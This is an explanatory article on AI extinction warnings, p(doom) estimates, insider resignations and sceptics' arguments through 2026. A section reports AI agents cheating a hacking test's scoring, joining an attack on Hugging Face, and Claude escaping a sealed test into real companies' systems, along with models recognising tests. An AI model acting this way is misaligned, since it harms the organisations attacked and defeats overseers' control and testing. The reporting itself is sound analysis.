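# AI extinction warnings: how the public and policymakers receive them and weigh them against economic forecasts

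## What the warnings and the economic forecasts claim

An extinction warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all humans. As early as 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would at some stage take control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Since 2023, the leaders of companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have also issued such warnings. Over the same period, economists and governments have forecast how much AI will add to output and how many jobs it will eliminate. Voters and legislators hear both the warnings and the forecasts, and whether they can sensibly compare them depends on what each claims.

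### What an extinction warning asserts

The warnings usually concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Humans control the fate of other species because they have mental abilities that other animals lack. If a machine had those abilities to a greater degree and pursued aims that conflicted with human ones, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. People could also misuse AI. For example, a terrorist could use it to help make a lethal, highly transmissible virus.

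Someone who warns of human extinction from AI may be claiming that it is possible, that it has a particular probability, that it is near, or that preventing it should rank above other goals. Listeners often treat these four claims as one, although a person can accept one and reject the rest.

Some critics of the warnings accept that AI could cause human extinction, which is the easiest of the warnings' claims to accept. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) allowed that recent progress had perhaps raised the chance that a future system would "go rogue and wipe out humanity", but denied that the world should treat this as a priority.

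Some speakers also give a probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. This is known as p(doom), a slang term that began on internet forums and spread among AI researchers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts his at 0%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99.9% or more. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave much higher answers.

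Ranking people by p(doom) tells a reader little, because they are not estimating the same thing. Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, put about 50% on humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on AI killing most or all people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has given more than 50% as his own impression and 10–20% once he takes everything into account. The estimates also cover different periods. The AI Impacts question covered the next 100 years and counted permanent disempowerment of humanity along with extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic (research on making AI act as people intend), said in September 2026 that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. A percentage conveys little without its time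 span. If the risk were spread evenly, which nobody thinks it is, 10% in ten years would be about 1% a year and 5% in a hundred years about 0.05% a year, a twentyfold difference.

Claims that the danger is near have become more common. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported that people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. In 2023, Lazar and colleagues supposed that most people warning about AI thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need an unforeseeable scientific advance.

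The claim about priority differs because it concerns what people should do. It depends on how bad the outcome would be, whether anything can reduce the risk, and what else needs attention. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still want governments to set aside other work to address it, while someone who puts it at 20% may think no available policy would help.

The term "existential risk" covers both the risk of human extinction and the risk of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. It would include a worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow, even if most people stayed alive. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also distinguishes decisive risks, where a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative ones, where a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until it fails. An official who speaks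 of existential risk may therefore mean something quite different from the death of everyone.

### The Statement on AI Risk

The best-known extinction warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. It states that reducing the danger of human extinction by AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and it names pandemics and nuclear war as examples. According to its short preamble, experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to show them how many others shared that concern.

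More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun of Meta, also signed. LeCun did not, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed. Signatories from well beyond the industry included professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons, a member of the US Congress and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

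This coalition was possible because the statement was short. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, and that the signatories disagreed about both the specific dangers and the remedies. Two months earlier, a letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had asked for a specific measure, a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few came from the leading laboratories.

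The May 2023 sentence contains two of the four claims. It presupposes that extinction is possible and states that reducing the risk should be a priority. It gives no probability or date, and the word "alongside" gives extinction the same priority as other dangers, not a higher one. Much of the coverage blurred the distinction between the priority of a risk and its size. The headline of the Center's own press release placed the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* described the statement as comparing the risk with that of nuclear war. The signatories had compared only priorities and had taken no position on whether the two dangers are equally large.

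Many journalists asked about the motives behind the warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that apocalyptic talk serves the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. It also included speculation by another writer, Alex Kantrowitz, that the campaign might be connected with executives' calls for regulation, since social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then gained a say in how legislators wrote them. The headline of Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested "more of the same hype". In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), John Mecklin, who edits the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was less critical, saying the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's dangers seriously and begin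 to manage them.

Some critics also complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms already under way. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made this case and added that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected that such critics were pushing existential risk aside or into the distant future. Hendrycks told the BBC that work on present problems can help with later ones and that nobody needed to choose between them.

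News language had by then moved towards alarm. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after OpenAI released its chatbot in November 2022. It uses frame semantics, which groups words by the kind of situation they evoke. "Risk" and "harm", for example, evoke a danger and perhaps someone exposed to it. After the release, a much larger share of the text evoked a warning. Mentions of danger in general also grew more than mentions of someone or something at risk, and the phrase "AI risks" appeared more often without an explanation of the risks. A before-and-after comparison cannot show what part, if any, the Statement played in this change, but it suggests that by mid-2023 many readers were seeing warnings that did not specify the danger.

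Governments answered cautiously. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told the public that "the government is looking very carefully at this", and spoke of AI helping paralysed people to walk and finding new antibiotics. He was already considering the warning alongside AI's benefits, some of which economic forecasts try to estimate.

### What an economic forecast asserts

An economic forecast of AI gives a quantity, the size of its change and a date. The quantity is usually one of three.

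Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Productivity is the amount of output an economy gets from its inputs. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity measures the output from a given amount of labour and capital together. Employment forecasts count jobs. A job is "exposed" to AI if AI could perform or assist with its tasks, but the worker may well keep it.

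A standard equation connects these quantities. Economists often write output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is GDP, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, A is total factor productivity and α is a number between 0 and 1, commonly about one third, that gives the weight of capital. In growth rates this becomes approximately

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L.

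In most forecasts, AI raises GDP by raising total factor productivity (A). If AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point, and capital and labour grow as before, GDP growth also rises by half a point. Some forecasts also include firms building more data centres, which adds to capital, or employing fewer people, which reduces labour.

Forecasters express results either as extra growth each year or as a total increase in GDP by a given date, and the two are easy to confuse because both turn up in news reports as "1%". An extra percentage point of growth every year for ten years leaves an economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise have been, roughly ten times the gain from an extra 1% of GDP after ten years.

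Statistical offices publish GDP and employment figures several times a year, so anyone can compare forecasts with the results and see which forecasters did well. The comparison is imperfect, because statisticians revise their figures and because checking a forecast of AI's own contribution requires an estimate of how the economy would have done without AI. But if a forecaster predicts that productivity growth will double by 2030, anyone will be able to see whether it did, and the forecaster can learn from any error.

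An extinction probability cannot be tested this way. If extinction happens, nobody remains to score the forecast, and if it does not, survival is only weak evidence of whether the forecast was accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance over ten years and another gives it 0.01%. If humanity survives the decade, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.99%, so the evidence favours the second by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. Weather forecasters make thousands of predictions, so we can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days to which they gave a 10% chance, but extinction forecasts have no comparable series of outcomes.

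Parts of a warning can still be checked. A prediction of superintelligence by 2030 can be checked in 2030, and incidents in which AI systems escape their developers' control are evidence about whether the feared course of events is plausible. Because these checks concern the steps towards extinction, they can make a high or low probability of extinction look more reasonable but cannot measure it.

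### How to read a poll

Evidence about how the public receives these claims comes mostly from polls, and the first thing to check in a poll is how the respondents were recruited. A probability sample draws people at random from the population, while an opt-in panel consists of volunteers, whose answers pollsters then weight to match the population by age, education and so on. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer. With 1,000 respondents and an even split, that is about 3 percentage points either way. For a change between two such polls it is over 4, so a rise from 40% to 43% may be due to chance alone. The formula covers only random sampling error, not the differences between volunteers and other people or the wording effect, a change in answers caused by the question's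 phrasing, options or order. When the Center for AI Safety released the Statement, it cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Believing that is not the same as expecting extinction, and a question that asked for a probability, or offered "not sure" as an answer, could have produced a very different figure from the same people.

### Main public moments, 2023 to December 2026

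- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the Statement on AI Risk.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
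- October 2025: Hundreds of public figures call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
- 21 July to 18 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclose that their models broke into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
- Early September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and Hubinger publicly gives his estimate.
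- 11 September 2026: More US lawmakers are calling for new rules after the two researchers' warnings, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes an essay calling on the industry to slow down.
- 28 September 2026: OpenAI halts the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, KTVU reports.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic makes its stock market debut after a record $81 billion offering, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.
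- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces that Anthropic will delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, WPXI reports.
- 2 December 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders calls AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

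## The case for acting on the warnings

Many AI researchers, and many people outside the industry, believe the warnings are sincere and should determine government policy on AI. They argue that the fear of laboratory staff is evidence, because staff see systems that outsiders do not. Some staff gave up money or a job to speak, which makes it hard to dismiss their fear as an act. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into real organisations, so loss of control is no longer hypothetical. And because extinction is irreversible, even a modest probability of it justifies precaution.

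### What the insiders said in 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatories, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wrote that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet. The newsletter writer considered these omissions deliberate and wise, because they let people sign without endorsing a particular account of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence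 Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, thought the signatories were understating the danger. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed over whether it had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster.

Jacob Coxon gave a blunter warning. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew over 150 million views in two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* pointed out that Coxon was talking about future systems that can improve themselves and acquire resources, not today's chatbots.

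Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him the same night, in posts that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced. Evan Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not the company's, of more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads its research on supervising AI that may outperform its supervisors, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees were more concerned.

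Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July. He proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on common limits, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*.

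At the end of the month Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI systems' capabilities and motivations, released filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute who had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's odds to a coin toss. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) repeated the figure of about 50% and called for an immediate pause in AI development.

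In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also warned in a post that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it, Common Dreams reported. He opposed any "handover" of society to AI and wanted the whole industry to leave its default path. The loss of control he described might or might not end in extinction.

### What insiders are in a position to know

Axios considered it reckless to ignore people who work with unreleased models, but the same article called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Both judgements are fair, because working at a lab gives people better knowledge of some things than of others.

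Coxon was well placed to know what his colleagues fear, which was the subject of his most quoted sentence. Staff also know how the models behave. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models now recognise when researchers are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. A DeepMind employee who signed the July letter said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when the stakes are real. A model that can tell a test from real use might pass every test and still be dangerous. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan also deserves weight, because producing one is a large part of his job.

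No one at an AI laboratory has seen a superintelligence. When insiders argue that one would escape control and that this would kill everyone, they rely on reasoning that outsiders can read and judge. Their testimony is therefore much better evidence that AI is advancing quickly and that safety methods are not ready than it is for any particular probability of extinction.

It also contains few specifics. Forlini complained that Coxon produced no emails or screenshots, named no project that anyone could shut down and proposed no law. She quoted Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company. Coxon himself told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race will have to cut corners, which is an argument about incentives that someone outside the industry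 could have made.

The speakers may not represent their colleagues, either. In a tally that thezvi reprinted, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, signatories of the July letter made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. People who did not sign may have agreed with the letter or never heard of it. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented among them, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade filmed 22 people and had released 12 of the interviews.

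The same article also reports a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts of a broader group of AI researchers. The 1,489 who answered its question about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. Serious concern therefore extends well beyond Palisade's contacts. But only about a tenth of those approached responded, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

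Marks's remark about seniority has two possible explanations. Senior staff may worry more because they know more, or the people who worried most may have joined early and risen through the ranks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traced Anthropic's founding to his belief that careful builders could reduce the risk. A company with that origin would tend to attract founders and early recruits who already took the danger seriously.

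### Who paid a price for speaking

Coxon made the clearest financial sacrifice. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep), and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would gain value if warnings like his make AI companies look valuable, and would probably lose value if they lead to strict regulation.

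Others also resigned. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in October because he thought the company's "culture is broken" (Milmo, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*). *The People Who Know AI Best Are Quitting* (Noetel, 2026) lists earlier departures: Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic in 2026. It also includes Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon. Turner objected to a military use of AI, so counting him among people who fear extinction makes the list look stronger than it is.

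Current employees risked less, and how much less depended on their employer. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the July signatory list on the day of publication. Of its 1,134 entries, 267, or nearly a quarter, are anonymous, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* that Zhao, at Meta, signed on the same day that his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival laboratories for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

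Irving had already left the companies and works for a non-profit, so he had no lab salary to lose. Amodei, Altman and Wang kept their jobs, and critics suspect that such warnings are also marketing. Anthropic did accept a commercial cost by delaying the training of its latest model. Wang announced nothing comparable at Meta. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the main point of the post but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to.

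When people make a sacrifice such as resigning, it is good evidence that they mean what they say. But sincere people can be wrong, and their sacrifice does not strengthen the argument that superintelligence would be lethal. Being paid by an AI laboratory does not make a warning false either. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told Palisade's audience that they should distrust her because the laboratory pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

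### What the 2026 incidents add

In July, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators cited by Smartmania say the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored and to cheat the scoring. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic's Claude broke out of a supposedly sealed test and entered the systems of three real companies, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has recorded further unauthorised actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

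These cases are good evidence for one part of the warnings, that capable agents can pursue a goal past the limits their developers set. Some people had called this science fiction, but they were wrong. Agents did it in large numbers and at two companies, and the barriers failed.

Those incidents are still a long way from extinction. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they wanted to harm people or hold on to power. He argued that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could cause a catastrophe, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. People could survive such a disaster. To predict extinction, one must also assume that abilities will keep growing faster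 than developers correct the faults, and that people will be unable to shut the systems down once they see the danger.

### Why a modest probability might be enough

The argument from precaution is meant to work even if nobody can settle those questions. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. On a simple expected-value test the precaution is worth taking if

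p × r × L > C.

If, for illustration, the loss from extinction is 1,000 times the cost of a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of extinction is above 1%. Hubinger's 10% and Irving's 50% are both well above that, so on these assumptions the choice between them does not affect the decision. Irving can therefore offer a number without claiming precision. He meant the 50% to convey that the most basic disagreements about AI safety remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so governments will have to act without an answer.

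The case for acting on the warnings is stronger because extinction can't be reversed. Safety rules for most technologies grew out of accidents, as investigators found out why something failed and regulators changed the rules, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

People who favour acting on the warnings often compare AI with ordinary products. Almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of death from a plane or a drug, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed, though inside an AI laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The researchers' figure rests on judgement, whereas an engineer's figure for a plane would rest on tests and crash records. The comparison still holds fairly well, because aviation regulators require the manufacturer to show that a new aircraft is safe rather than waiting for proof that it is dangerous. By Hubinger's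 account, no one can yet show that superintelligence is safe.

A weakness of the argument is that if L is large enough, almost any p satisfies the inequality, so the same reasoning would justify costly precautions against any imaginable disaster. Its proponents therefore need independent grounds for thinking that p is more than tiny, and they have to find those in the testimony and the incidents.

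The value of r is as uncertain as p and gets less attention. A pause in one country removes little risk if another country carries on, and it could add risk if the other is less careful. Delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and a permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe.

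A single value of p can also mislead by suggesting that the risk is fixed. In his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea of "grim cosmic dice" and argued that the right choices could make the risks very small. Paul Christiano's September warning was also conditional. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and said that most people could then die. Conditional warnings are more useful to a legislator than a bare percentage because they show what would have to change.

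### "Why do you keep building it?"

People who take these warnings seriously disagree about whether to keep working at AI companies. Nanda said he would leave DeepMind if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in Palisade's series, left the company because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

Noetel's article, which Down To Earth also published as *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*, gives three reasons why companies keep building AI. They believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and that a less responsible rival will build it if they stop.

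The argument that researchers need to build stronger models to learn about safety is weaker than it was. Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, safety researchers already have plenty to study, and the need to learn is a poor reason to train a stronger model soon.

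Rivalry between companies is the main argument for building AI despite fearing it. Amodei argues that a careful company at the front pushes others to be more careful, which he calls a race to the top. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. According to Goedecke, a blogger outside the laboratories, some researchers believe that the first company to reach superintelligence could stop everyone else from building it. That belief gives people who fear superintelligence a reason to build it faster.

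Others who hold this view think the companies rely too heavily on competition as a reason not to slow down. Coxon described a sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helps justify pressing on. Irving told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerate the extent to which the problem is purely one of coordination. He thinks a company doing something very dangerous should slow down whether or not the others do.

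Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

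## The case for doubting the warnings

Much of the case for acting on the warnings depends on trusting what people at AI companies say. Some sceptics reply that the companies profit from fear, and others that nobody has a method for estimating the probability of extinction. Either objection can hold without the other, because whether someone profits from a warning doesn't determine whether they have good evidence for it.

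### Warnings as advertising

A technology that could end civilisation must be powerful, so warnings about AI can be useful to the companies selling it. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the alarm of people like Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei helps to sell AI, "intentional or not". He argued that companies preparing trillion-dollar share offerings need to convince investors that they own something extraordinary. He did not accuse anyone of lying, and he thought the risks could be real.

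The claim is modest enough to accept easily, but it is hard to test. Confirming it would require showing that investors pay more for a company after its leaders talk about extinction. Serazio's own research suggests that the pitch, if it is one, is not aimed at the public. He studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, with offers of help with book clubs and children's fan letters.

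In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* made the same distinction between investors and customers. Talk of danger puts off customers, but it helps companies raise money by suggesting that only a few can build AI safely. Amodei's argument that careful developers should lead the field fits this pitch, and Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, thought the warnings were partly fundraising, along with self-justification and a little ego. But several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI by 2028. Warnings that make voters want to ban a product are a poor way to sell it, which is some reason to think the alarm is not calculated. Most of the remarks Axios collected were about lost jobs and social disruption, not extinction.

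Sam Altman, who signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, has accused a rival of marketing through fear. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Altman sells a competing product, and the warning he criticised was about cyberattacks. The Claude break-ins that became public by September show that Anthropic had not invented the hacking ability. Outsiders could check that claim within months, which they cannot do with a warning of extinction.

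### Rules that favour incumbents

Companies might also gain from the laws that fear produces, through regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to suit the firms they should restrain. If frightened legislators demand licences and expensive tests, OpenAI can spread the cost over billions of dollars of revenue, but a start-up cannot, and a group that gives its models away has no revenue. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology "prophets" more broadly for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

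A company's lobbying partly tests whether its warnings are self-serving. A company that wanted to shut out smaller rivals would ask for demanding rules. In the autumn of 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) described it as similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker, and in *AI #191* he called the company's first explanations unconvincing. A weak bill fits a different form of regulatory capture, in which a company accepts regulation and then drafts lenient rules for itself. That would also be self-serving, but extinction warnings would be a strange way to get such rules, because legislators who fear extinction are likely to want a stronger bill.

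### How much the motive matters

Altman was warning about AI before he had a product to sell, which counts against the idea that he invented the fear as marketing. In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A sceptic can answer that a new laboratory needs donors and recruits as much as an old one needs customers. The early date also doesn't rule out that the fear became useful to him later.

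People with less to gain have given the same warnings. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares shielded him from the charge of profiting. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity; if the pledge covers his OpenAI shares, there is little financial reason left to suspect him. Geoffrey Hinton had already resigned from Google when he gave his 10–20% estimate of the risk of extinction over the next thirty years, according to Doyle.

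Some of those who warn have even tried to undermine an AI company's stock sale. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement condemning the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Investors still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so Serazio could fairly point out that talk of catastrophe had not deterred them.

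A sentence in Anthropic's filing for that share offering shows how hard it is to separate the two uses. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. He found this frightening, but an investor might read it as a promise of growth. American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, so Anthropic also had a strong reason to write only what it believed.

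A self-serving claim can still be true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, granted that the executives' motives may be selfish but thought that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, dismissed attacks on people linked to AI safety as ad hominem. He is right when others can check the argument. But when a chief executive only states a probability, listeners have to take his word for it, so what he stands to gain matters. Possible selfish motives are therefore a reason to discount executives' numbers, but not the reasoning behind the warnings or the break-ins of 2026, which outside investigators examined.

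### Why nobody can calculate the probability

Even if the executives' estimates are discounted, others come from people with no financial stake in AI companies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, asked in 2024 what any such estimate could be based on. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, starts from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a forecast leads a government to restrict the open release of AI models, for example, the people who lose out are entitled to an explanation, so the forecaster has to be able to justify the forecast to a sceptic.

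Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. A Greek exit from the eurozone had no precedent, but it resembled earlier failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of one.

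A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests then help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Asteroids are purely physical systems that equations can describe, but the risk from AI depends on research progress and political choices, for which no such equations exist. People have built models anyway. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates combined the probabilities of a chain of events and reached a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He warned that averages like this mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Such a model makes its assumptions visible, but the assumptions are still guesses.

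What remains is personal judgement. People often trust a forecaster's judgement because of a good record, without asking for an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record can show who is good at estimating very rare events. Suppose that forecaster F always states the true probability of an event, and that forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor of ε = 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred. Under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, F's average lead over all events is of the order of ε². Luck gives each forecaster's score a variance of about 0.1, so after N forecasts the noise in the average is about √(0.1/N). For F's lead to stand out, the noise must be much smaller than ε², which requires roughly

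N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts.

With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the number of forecasts needed is about a trillion. These figures are so large partly because Narayanan and Kapoor gave F and G different events to forecast. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. The conclusion still holds, because that is far more than anyone can ask of a forecaster.

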